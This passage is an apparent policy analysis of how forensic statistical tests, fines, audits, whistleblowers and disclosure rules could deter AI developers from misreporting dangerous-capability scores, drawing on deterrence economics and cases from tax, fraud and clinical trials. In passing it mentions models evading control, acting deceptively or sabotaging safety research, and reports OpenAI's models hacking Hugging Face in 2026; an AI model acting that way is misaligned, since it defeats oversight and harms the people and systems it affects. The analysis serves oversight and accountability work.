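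A bias that changes sign can disappear from the average. A developer might overstate its coding scores by 2 points and understate its hacking scores by 2 points. Both gaps would favour the developer, but they would average zero. Recording each gap as positive when it favours the developer solves this, unless the developer's interest changes, for example because it starts to want a reputation for powerful and dangerous models. If four of eight gaps had a true bias of +4 points and the other four −4, each with a standard error of 2.7, the mean gap would be close to zero, but Q would average about 25 instead of 7.

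A monitor can catch a bias in either direction by running a second e-value that bets the opposite way. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI models read financial charts, uses such a pair and notes that this doubles the false-alarm rate. Raising both alarm thresholds from 40 to 80 brings the rate back to 2.5%. If the bias reverses halfway through a series, losses from the earlier releases can still delay the alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions a related tool, the e-detector, which looks for the point where a stream of results changes.

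## Calculating whether a small chance of detection deters misreporting

A check with a standard error of 2.7 points detects a 3-point bias about one time in five. Whether that chance deters a developer depends on how much it would gain from the bias and how much it would lose if someone exposed the bias.

### Becker's condition and the correction for false alarms

The usual way to weigh these comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats breaking a rule as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to end up better off than by spending their time and money on something else. The expected value of an offence is

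p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U(x) is how much the offender values having x. For someone who cares only about the average outcome and is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − p × f. A risk-neutral developer therefore misreports when its gain exceeds the chance of punishment times the penalty. A 20% chance of a $40 million penalty costs $8 million on average, so it would not deter a developer that expects to gain $10 million.

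In this formula, the offender keeps the gain even after conviction. That assumption fits an early release, because a fine cannot restore the weeks competitors lost.

The formula also assumes that honest people are never punished. A forensic test flags 2.5% of unbiased reports, so if every flag brings a penalty F, an honest developer expects to pay 0.025 × F. A dishonest one expects to pay the power times F. Only the difference gives a developer a reason to be honest, so the condition for deterring a gain G is

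(power − false-alarm rate) × F > G.

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) lists such errors among the main extensions of the basic theory. The table shows the smallest penalty that deters misreporting, as a multiple of the gain from it, when the standard error is 2.7 points.

| Hidden bias | Power | Penalty needed, ignoring false alarms | Penalty needed, with the correction |
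|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5.6% | 18 times the gain | 32 times |
| 2 points | 11.1% | 9.0 times | 11.6 times |
| 3 points | 19.8% | 5.1 times | 5.8 times |
| 5 points | 45.7% | 2.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 7.6 points | 80% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

The correction barely changes the penalty needed at 80% power, but it nearly doubles the penalty needed to deter a 1-point bias. If honest differences in method raised the false-alarm rate to 10%, the multiple for a 3-point bias would rise from 5.8 to about 10. If a test flags honest and dishonest reports equally often, no penalty is large enough to deter misreporting.

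Small biases are the hardest to deter, and a threshold can make them as profitable as large ones. A developer whose model scores 1 point above a threshold has to hide only slightly more than 1 point to avoid the safeguards and get the full benefit of an earlier release. A penalty of six times the gain would deter the developer from hiding 3 points but not 2.

### From a flag to a penalty

These multiples assume that someone runs the test and that every flag leads to punishment. If only a share s of flags does, the condition becomes

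(power − false-alarm rate) × s × F > G.

If one flag in four leads to a penalty, the multiple rises from 5.8 to 23 at 19.8% power, and from 1.3 to 5.2 at 80% power. If one in ten does, the multiples are 58 and 13. A regulator therefore deters misreporting as much by doubling the share of flags it acts on as by doubling the penalty.

If every flag were punished automatically, deterring a $100 million gain at 19.8% power would take a penalty of $578 million. An honest developer would then expect to lose about $14 million on each report that was checked, which would give it a strong reason to publish fewer scores.

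Investigating flags before imposing penalties would prevent most punishment of honest developers. Suppose investigators confirm a quarter of the flags on biased reports but only one in forty of those on honest reports. The penalty needed to deter a 3-point bias is then about 20 times the gain from it, slightly less than if a quarter of all flags led to punishment. An honest developer's risk of punishment falls from 1 in 160 to 1 in 1,600 for each report checked. Investigators would need the developer's internal records to be this accurate.

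### What current laws charge for a false statement

A gain of $100 million is a reasonable test case. If a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion expects a new model to add 5% to its sales, releasing it 18 days earlier brings in about $100 million, or $5.5 million a day. Not all of that would be profit, but beating a competitor to market could be worth more than the early sales.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.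 The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Misreporting a score on a biological weapons test could therefore break the law if the difference was material, as it might be near a threshold, but inflating a mathematics score almost certainly would not. A second ban covers statements by developers with annual revenue above $500 million about following their own safety frameworks. Only these large developers face the civil penalty, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is at most $1 million per violation.

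Both bans exempt a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerely believing an unreasonably low score would not be enough.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same bans and exemption. It sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximums were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has adopted the same bans, with New York's penalties, in its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

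The European Union can impose much larger fines. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if the provider was only negligent. The article covers breaches of the Act's rules for these models, refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate, and giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". That phrase appears in a clause about the Commission's requests for information, so it seems to cover what a provider tells the Commission. A provider that published a misleading system card could probably be fined only if the card broke another rule or the provider repeated the misleading result in a reply to the Commission.

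The next table shows the largest gain that each maximum penalty would deter if every flag led to it. The EU row uses the developer with $40 billion in turnover.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Gain deterred at 19.8% power | Gain deterred at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $0.17 million | $0.78 million |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $0.17 million | $0.78 million |
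| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | $0.52 million | $2.3 million |
| EU | $1.2 billion | $208 million | $930 million |

For a $100 million gain, the state penalties are too small by a factor of hundreds. A prosecutor might count several false statements in one report as separate violations, or add a charge that the developer ignored its own framework. But it would take 100 violations at $1 million each to cancel the gain even if detection were certain, and 578 at 19.8% power. New York's original maximum of $30 million would also have been too low.

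The maximum EU fine would deter the $100 million gain if at least 48% of flags led to the full fine. The actual share is likely to be much lower, because the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the breach, keep the fine proportionate, and give the provider a hearing, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. For a developer with less than about $19 billion in turnover, even the full fine after every flag would be too small.

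### Costs that are not fines

For a large developer in the United States, most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from other losses. At 19.8% power, deterring a $100 million gain requires a loss of $578 million, about 1.4% of a year's revenue for the developer in the example. Losing a few large customers could cost that much.

These losses are much harder to estimate than fines. Customers who buy a model for its coding ability might not care that the developer understated its knowledge of virology. Governments and banks might care a lot, since they rely on a supplier's statements about security. Some employees joined because they trusted the company's approach to safety. If a research team left, the next model could be delayed by more time than the false score saved on the last one, but it is also possible that nobody would leave.

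The duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws add to those under other laws, so investors could also bring a securities claim over a false safety statement. They would generally have to show that the statement was important to them and that it caused them to lose money. Damages against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could far exceed any state penalty, but a claim based on a 3-point gap in a test score would be hard to win.

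The safety laws themselves give private plaintiffs little help. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations. California does not expressly bar them, but only its attorney general can seek the civil penalty, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out.

The damage also depends on how convincing the flag is. If people think biased reports are rare, a developer flagged by a weak test will still seem probably innocent, and many customers would reasonably wait for more evidence. One statistical result is therefore less likely to hurt a developer with a good reputation, although that developer has more to lose if misreporting is proven.

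A tester could use a wide range for these costs. If exposure would cost between $50 million and $5 billion, the largest gain for which a check with 19.8% power would deter misreporting is between $9 million and $865 million. The $100 million gain lies within that range, so the calculation is too imprecise to show whether the check would deter misreporting in that case. Evidence on how much exposed companies in other industries have lost would narrow the range more than refining the statistics further.

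### Other routes to detection

A developer that shades a score also has to worry about people who can see more than the published report.

Outside testers may be the most persistent of these. They can re-run an evaluation for as long as the model is available, and better tools may later reveal abilities that the developer's report missed. But a higher score with new tools doesn't show that the developer could have achieved it at the time.

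Employees may know about an unreported run that no outsider could infer from the scores. California forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

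The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the testing team would probably qualify, but an engineer who happened to see the results might not. It covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention journalists or independent researchers. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's law does not address whistleblowers, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

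Government institutes such as the UK's AISI can test models themselves, sometimes before release. In the EU, the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can fine a provider that refuses. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the EU's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*. An advantage of government tests is that the developer may not know in advance which tasks they will include, but their scores are as noisy as those of any other re-run.

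Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company, could watch a test as it happens, count the runs and see which checkpoint the staff used. They would not need a statistical test to discover that the developer ran an evaluation five times and reported the lowest score. Their value depends on whether they can see records without requesting each one, and whether they can publish a disagreement without the company's consent. An evaluator who spends years with the same team may come to share its assumptions.

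Audits offer periodic rather than continuous access. The law firm Akerman argues that California and New York do not yet have a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

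In the Illinois audit, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it but may redact parts. The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that contains the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor would have grounds to compare a reported score with the test logs.

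The law does not require the auditor to do so, or to repeat any test. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls. An auditor could meet that standard by confirming that the developer had a testing procedure and followed it, without noticing that the procedure tended to produce low scores. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and may restrict note-taking and copying, which would make it difficult to analyse thousands of test results.

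### How the chances accumulate

If several routes are independent, the chance that at least one exposes a biased report is one minus the product of the chances that each misses it:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₖ).

False accusations accumulate in the same way. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation, since nobody has measured these rates for AI developers.

| Route | How often | Chance of exposing a 3-point bias | Chance of accusing an honest developer |
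|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic test | Once | 19.8% | 2.5% |
| Independent re-run | Every year | 10% | 2.5% |
| Whistleblower | Every year | 5% | 0.5% |
| Audit | Every year | 10% | 1% |
| Government institute | Every year | 5% | 0.5% |

Together they would give these results:

| Time since the report | Biased report exposed | Honest developer accused | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic test only | 20% | 2.5% | 5.8 times the gain |
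| 1 year | 41% | 7% | 2.9 times |
| 3 years | 69% | 15% | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | 83% | 22% | 1.6 times |

Each route in this example has at most a 20% chance of success in a year, but together they would expose more than two-thirds of biased reports within three years. In that time, 15% of honest developers would also have faced an accusation, which is another reason to investigate before punishing.

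Real routes are unlikely to be independent. A safeguard that weakens the public model could mislead everyone who tests that model, and a developer that deletes the log of an embarrassing run hides it from the auditor and the embedded evaluator. In the extreme case where the four yearly routes always succeed or fail together within a year, their combined chance of exposing misreporting is only that of the best route, 10% a year. The chance of exposure after three years would then be 42% instead of 69%.

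Late exposure also deters less. A company that discounts future money at 20% a year would value a $100 million penalty three years away at $58 million today. By then the model may be obsolete, and the developer may have withdrawn it, which would make it impossible to re-run the tests. Written records could last longer. The three state laws require developers to keep for five years any information they redact from published documents, but this doesn't cover every test log.

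Shading more reports increases both the chance of detection and the money gained. A developer that hides 3 points in each of six reports collects the gain six times, but has a 73% chance that a forensic test will flag at least one report, compared with 14% for an honest developer. If the punishment for each flag covers only that report, the condition for deterrence is the same as for a single release. Deterrence is stronger if one flag leads investigators to reopen earlier reports, or if a single exposure destroys the trust that all the developer's releases depend on.

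### Where the model breaks down

Becker's condition applies to a developer that knows it is misreporting and weighs the gain against the penalty. Staff whose motivated judgement lowers a score may believe they are reporting honestly, and so never make that comparison. A higher penalty would not deter them, because they don't expect it to apply to them.

A penalty can still influence the managers who supervise testing. If they know that a careless test could cost the company money, they have a reason to require a fixed number of runs or have a second team check the settings. Laws that punish negligence encourage this more than laws that punish only deliberate lies. The EU's fines explicitly cover negligence, and the state laws come close by exempting a statement only if it is reasonable as well as sincere. Illinois's audit of internal controls also examines the procedures that let motivated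 judgement affect the results.

The people who decide what to report may also have different incentives from the company. Polinsky and Shavell list this principal-agent problem among their extensions. Suppose a manager would receive a $500,000 bonus for releasing a model on time and lose $2 million in future earnings if caught. At 19.8% power, the expected loss after correcting for false alarms is about $346,000. That is less than the bonus, so the manager would gain on average by biasing the score, even if doing so would be ruinous for the company. The manager might also leave before anyone discovers the bias. The fines in the state laws and in Article 101 fall on the developer, not on individual employees.

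Individual incentives can also favour honesty. A tester with no bonus at stake gains little from a false score and risks their professional reputation. If ten people know about an unreported run and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. A scheme that requires many people to cooperate is therefore riskier than one in which a single manager chooses which number to publish.

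Caps on penalties limit how far punishment can make up for weak detection. In Becker's model, a risk-neutral offender responds only to the product of probability and punishment, so a society can save money on enforcement by catching few people and punishing them severely. If the maximum penalty is F and the gain from misreporting is G, deterrence requires the gap between the test's power and its false-alarm rate to exceed G/F. If the gain is larger than the cap, no test is powerful enough. With the $1.2 billion EU maximum and a $100 million gain, 10.8% power would be enough if every flag led to the full fine. If only one in ten did, the test would need 86% power.

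Attitudes to risk also matter. A company that dislikes risk would fear a 2% chance of losing $5 billion more than a 20% chance of losing $500 million, although both cost $100 million on average. A struggling company might prefer the 2% chance, because a $5 billion penalty would bankrupt it and it could not lose more than it owns. Judges commonly believed that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment. Becker argued that, if so, offenders must be risk-seekers. Evidence from real enforcement is needed to tell whether that applies to companies.

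A developer's decision to misreport depends on the chance of detection it expects, which may differ from the true chance. With a penalty of $250 million and a gain of $100 million, a developer that believes a test has 50% power would report honestly, because the expected extra penalty is $119 million. If it knew the power was 19.8%, the expected extra penalty would be only $43 million, and it would misreport the score. Overestimating detection can therefore make a weak check deter more misreporting than its true power would, at least until the developer sees competitors misreport without being punished.

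An outside tester who publishes an honest power calculation might weaken this deterrent effect. Keeping the calculation secret would probably not help much, because the developer knows how many questions the test contains and how much its scores vary between runs, and can do the calculation itself. It may also be able to choose the evaluation with the fewest tasks, where outsiders have the least chance of finding a bias. A developer that underestimates the chance of detection, by contrast, misreports even though the true expected penalty outweighs the gain, and it may learn of its mistake only when someone exposes it. A regulator can correct that mistake with little effort by announcing that it will check, describing how, and publishing what it does about confirmed cases.

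## Checking the deterrence calculation against real cases

In Becker's model, a regulator can make up for a weak check with a large penalty. But if companies respond mainly to the chance of getting caught, the regulator needs a better check. Nobody has tested how AI developers respond, but researchers have studied deterrence in crime, tax, corporate fraud and scientific reporting, where both the chance of detection and the punishment vary widely.

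Criminologists have the most evidence on deterrence. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Nagin (2013) reviewed decades of research on policing, imprisonment and the death penalty. He found much more consistent evidence for a deterrent effect from the certainty of punishment than from its severity. Putting more police in high-crime places tends to reduce crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences does little. Almost all the evidence on certainty concerns the chance of getting caught, so there is less evidence on whether a higher chance of punishment after capture also deters.

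The review's main weakness here is that it mostly covers street crime. Someone who steals a car on impulse may not know the sentence, whereas a developer's lawyers can look up the maximum fine. Severity may therefore matter more to companies than to car thieves.

### Cheap checks that catch most errors

Statcheck is a free program that recalculates the p-values in a scientific article from the test statistics and degrees of freedom (a number that depends mainly on the sample size) usually reported with them. Before journals used the program, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) ran it on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. About one article in eight had an error that might have changed a conclusion.

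*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two journals that had added statcheck to peer review with two similar journals that had not. It covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics from before and after the change. Errors fell considerably faster in the journals that used statcheck, including errors that changed whether a result was significant at the 0.05 level.

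The journals were not assigned at random, and a journal that adopts statcheck may be tightening its standards in other ways too. The comparison also cannot separate deterrence from correction. Some authors may have checked their numbers more carefully because they expected the program to find mistakes, while others may have made the same mistakes as before and fixed them when an editor pointed them out. The publisher PsychOpen uses the program for correction, running it on accepted papers and having authors fix the errors before publication. Readers benefit either way, but only deterrence would improve papers that nobody checks.

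Statcheck's success depends on its task being unusually easy. In an interview on the Association for Psychological Science's *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, Nuijten says that the program returns results within a second but cannot identify which of the inconsistent numbers is wrong or why. It can also wrongly flag a p-value that was properly adjusted for multiple tests, so an author could pass the check by leaving out an adjustment that the analysis needs.

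### Tax returns with and without a second source

A Danish experiment comes closer to a developer's decision, because its participants could gain money by reporting falsely. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups a letter threatening an audit.

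Third parties such as employers and banks report some income directly to the tax authority, and taxpayers report the rest themselves. In the working-paper version, Kleven and colleagues used the audits to estimate an evasion rate of 0.3% for third-party-reported income and 37% for self-reported income. The overall rate was only about 2% because third parties reported 95% of all income.

Both an earlier audit and a threatening letter led people to report more of their own income, and letters that stated a higher chance of audit had a larger effect. This is direct evidence of deterrence because the letters were assigned at random. The comparison between the two kinds of income is weaker evidence, because people with a lot of self-reported income may differ from those who live on a salary, and an audit measures only the evasion it finds.

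An AI developer's score resembles third-party-reported income if a government institute has measured it independently and the developer knows this before publishing. But the institute's measurement has a standard error, whereas a bank knows exactly how much interest it paid. If the standard error is 2.7 points, the developer can misreport its score by 3 points and still have an 80% chance of passing the forensic test.

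### Serious penalties and a one-in-three chance of detection

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated how much fraud at large American companies goes undetected. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Its former clients had to find new auditors and came under intense scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier. If fraud had been equally common at other companies, and the scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, the share normally detected is

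detection rate at other companies / detection rate at Andersen's former clients.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that ordinary scrutiny catches about one-third of the corporate frauds that intense scrutiny would reveal. The true share of frauds caught is probably lower, because even intense scrutiny misses some. They also estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% interval from 7% to 14%.

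Ignoring false accusations, a one-third chance of detection deters a risk-neutral company only if the penalty is more than three times the gain. Fraud can lead to lawsuits, large fines and prison, so many executives must have thought the penalty was too small, they would not get caught, or someone else would bear it. The one-third estimate relies on a single episode, and it would understate detection if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest. It also doesn't show how much fraud there would have been if detection had been more likely.

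### Certain detection with no fines

American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of measuring the last participant's main outcome. Anyone can compare the dates and see who is late. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined all 4,209 trials they could identify whose results were legally due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% in total, counting late reports. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. They found no record of any fines, though they estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion, or about $1.6 million for each of the 2,487 trials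 not reported on time.

They blame the lack of enforcement, but their study has no comparison group of similar trials under strict enforcement. It also doesn't show how many sponsors would have reported without the law. Some sponsors clearly had reasons to report other than fines, since nearly two-thirds of the trials eventually had results.

By February 2024, reporting had risen to 77% of 20,855 trials, according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, although the FDA had still imposed no fines. The increase may not be a response to scrutiny, because sponsors had much more time to report the older trials.

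By December 2023 the FDA had also sent five formal notices of noncompliance, which name the sponsor publicly and warn of a fine. The campaign group UAEM calls these notices "highly successful in yielding compliance". This is weak evidence, because there were only five cases, the FDA chose them, and UAEM was campaigning for more notices. Still, a letter about one overdue trial may deter sponsors more than a general law that nobody enforces. After a petition from UAEM, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings too but refused to start imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

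The table puts these cases beside what Becker's condition would lead us to expect.

| Setting | Chance of detection | Usual consequence | Expected from Becker's condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in journals using statcheck | High | Correction before publication | Fewer errors, if corrections are a nuisance | Faster fall than at similar journals |
| Danish income reported by a third party | Near certain | Repayment and possible penalties | Almost no evasion | 0.3% evaded |
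| Danish self-reported income | Low without an audit | Repayment and possible penalties | More evasion | 37% evaded |
| Fraud at large US companies | About one in three | Lawsuits, fines, sometimes prison | Deterrence if the penalty exceeds three times the gain | About 10% of companies a year |
| Late US trial results | Near certain | Seldom even a formal notice | No deterrence from fines | 59% not reported on time |

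Near-certain detection worked well when a consequence followed automatically, even one as mild as having to correct a number. It worked much less well for clinical trials, where sponsors could see that other violators faced no consequences. Where most fraud escaped detection, a good deal of it persisted despite heavy penalties. The settings differ in too many other ways for the table to establish cause, but it gives little support to the idea that a large maximum fine can make up for a check that rarely finds anything.

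### How AI developers have responded to criticism

In two cases from 2025, a developer published safety results after outsiders complained that they were missing. Google added dangerous capability results to its Gemini 2.5 Pro card within weeks, but it had already promised them, so the criticism may only have sped up their release. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly, and xAI published a model card in August.

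An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena. After critics complained about it, the site's operators tested the version Meta had released. That version ranked 32nd, TechCrunch reported in April 2025.

Developers have been slower to change a disputed method. Meta's third set of hacking tests kept the set-up that Google's security researchers had found unrealistically hard, but Meta released it only about a month after Google's critique and may have already finished the tests. When Epoch AI measured a much lower FrontierMath score for o3 than OpenAI had announced, OpenAI explained that the public model was different.

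Developers plausibly find it easier to supply a missing document than to correct a result, since supplying the document doesn't require admitting that an earlier result was wrong. But these cases are a few well-known disputes, and they would not include a developer that quietly fixed a score before publication. A change that follows criticism also may not be a response to it.

### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

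The clearest test of whether criticism can lead to punishment began in February 2026, weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High risk for hacking. Its framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, such as measures to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

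OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the new model's safety report. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on proxy evaluations and internal experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

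Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan reports no official action and no further tests or added safeguards in response to the complaint. The state could have been investigating privately, so the lack of a public penalty is not evidence that it rejected the allegation.

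The group based this allegation on the public framework and safety report and made it within days, without needing a statistical test. The parties mostly disagreed about what the framework required, which more precise scores could not have settled. But the outcome also depended partly on a self-assessment. On OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards were not required because the autonomy result was low. That result rested on internal judgement, which outsiders could not replace with a better measurement.

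OpenAI did change its position on SB 53 after a more serious event. It lobbied against the law in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), but in August 2026, a month after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it called for the law to go further. The hack is a more likely cause of this change than the Midas Project's complaint, and an expert quoted in Fortune suggested that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead over its competitors. OpenAI's support for a stronger law does not show that it reports scores more accurately.

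### What carries over to a few large companies

The result most likely to apply to AI developers is the difference in how taxpayers report income with and without a second source. Like an individual taxpayer, any organisation should hesitate to publish a number that someone else can immediately contradict. The statcheck result should carry over to equally mechanical problems, such as counts that don't add up to the stated number of tasks, but not to disagreements about elicitation.

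Evidence from clinical trials suggests that large organisations may report more reliably even without fines. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and about twelve times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Sponsors may therefore miss deadlines through poor organisation as much as through calculation. But once a company's trial was overdue, it was more likely than other late trials to stay unreported, which could happen if the company was hiding some of the results.

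Listed companies are the closest match to AI developers in size and in the money at stake. If we use the fraud estimate as a rough guess and assume that 10% of self-assessments are biased, one flagged by a forensic test with 19.8% power would have a 47% chance of being biased. Securities fraud is much more serious than choosing a convenient test run, so the true rate of reporting bias could easily be several times higher or lower.

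Because there are only a few frontier developers, they also learn about enforcement differently. A taxpayer in Denmark seldom knows what happened to others after an audit, whereas every AI company would hear about the first penalty under SB 53. A single well-supported case could therefore raise the whole industry's estimate of the risk of a penalty, and years of ignored allegations could lower it.

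### Evidence that would show deterrence

If deterrence works perfectly, a monitor finds no biased reports, but a weak test often finds none even when reports are biased. If six reports in a year were all biased by 3 points, the forensic test would have a 27% chance of flagging none of them. A year without flags is only modest evidence that developers are reporting honestly, and no evidence that they are doing so because of the test.

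The small number of companies limits a before-and-after comparison. If each of four developers were as likely to improve as to get worse by chance, all four would improve one time in sixteen, or 6.3%. That is above the 2.5% false-alarm rate, so even improvement by all four would not be statistically significant.

An experiment like the Danish one could work within a single release. Suppose a government institute can re-run 20 of a developer's tests. It chooses ten at random, tells the developer before testing begins that it will re-run those ten, and says nothing about the others. After publication it re-runs all 20. If the developer skews only the scores it thinks won't be checked, the bias will be larger for the unannounced tests.

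With a standard error of 2.7 points for each gap, and independent errors, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

2.7 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 1.2 points.

The experiment would detect the removal of a 3-point bias 70% of the time after one release and 94% of the time after two. Unlike pooling, random assignment also cancels out any constant difference between the institute's software and the developer's, because that difference affects both groups equally. For 30-task hacking tests, where each gap has a standard error of 12.9 points, the minimum detectable difference after one release is still about 16 points.

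The developer might respond to the announcement by testing everything more carefully, because the same team runs all 20 tests. Both groups would then improve, and the experiment would show no difference between them even though the announcement had worked. Once the developer learned that the institute also re-ran the unannounced tests, the two groups would no longer face different risks.

Internal records would help to separate deterrence from correction. An evaluator working inside the company could record the scores in the first draft of a system card, before any reviewer comments, and compare them with the full log of runs. If announcing a check makes first drafts more accurate, the announcement has changed the staff's behaviour. If the drafts are just as biased and only the published versions improve, the reviewers are correcting the bias, and it would probably return if the reviews stopped.

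## Allowing for developers who respond by disclosing less

A forensic test works only on numbers that a developer publishes. If outsiders start punishing suspicious scores, a developer can make its scores more accurate, but it can also publish fewer of them. Even honest developers have a reason to publish less, because a false alarm could lead to a penalty. For example, a developer could write only "the model remains below our threshold," which contains no numbers to test.

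Coarsening means replacing precise results with less informative ones. The mildest form is rounding a score, and the next is giving a range, such as 40–50%. A developer can also report only a pass or fail, or give a verbal judgement such as "limited capability". It can drop the test from the report, or put the exact results in a confidential annex that only a regulator or auditor sees.

### The statistical cost of a vague result

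Suppose a developer reports scores in bands w points wide and the tester uses the middle of each band. If scores are spread evenly across the bands, the rounding error has a standard deviation of w/√12. Adding it to the usual standard error of 2.7 points gives

SE = √(2.7² + w²/12).

Ten-point bands raise the standard error to 3.95 points. The number of reports a tester needs roughly doubles, because it depends on the square of the standard error. The power to detect a 3-point bias in a single report falls from 19.8% to about 11.5%, and the penalty needed to deter that bias rises from 5.8 to about 11 times the gain.

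With a pass or fail verdict, the tester can only compare how often the developer passes with how often an honest developer would. Suppose independent re-runs put a model's true score exactly at the threshold, and honest scores vary around it by 2.7 points. An honest developer would report a score below the threshold half the time, and one that understates its scores by 2 points would do so 77% of the time. For small biases, a pass or fail verdict multiplies the number of reports needed by

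Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c)) / φ(c)²,

where c is the distance from the true score to the threshold in standard errors. The multiple is π/2, or about 1.6, when the threshold is at the true score, and 7.6 when it is two standard errors away. For a 2-point bias it also matters which side of the threshold the model is on.

| What the developer publishes | Reports needed to detect a 2-point bias |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 15 |
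| Score rounded to a whole point | 15 |
| Five-point bands | 19 |
| Ten-point bands | 31 |
| Twenty-point bands | 80 |
| Pass or fail, true score at the threshold | 25 |
| Pass or fail, true score 5.4 points above the threshold | 64 |
| Pass or fail, true score 5.4 points below the threshold | 243 |
| Verbal judgement, dropped test or confidential annex | No test possible from outside |

The figure of 243 is so high because an honest developer whose model is 5.4 points below the threshold passes about 98% of the time, and the bias raises this only to 99.7%, a change that is hard to detect. At 10 points below, nearly every report is a pass with or without the bias.

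The figures for bands hold only if the rounding error averages out. If a developer's scores keep falling near the top of a band, the tester will keep underestimating them, and more reports won't help. A developer that chooses its bands after seeing the scores can arrange this.

### Why silence should be read as bad news

A classic argument in economics implies that disclosing less should not work. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) each considered a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it at no cost. Buyers who understand the seller's incentives assume that a seller who says nothing is hiding low quality, so every seller except the worst prefers to disclose.

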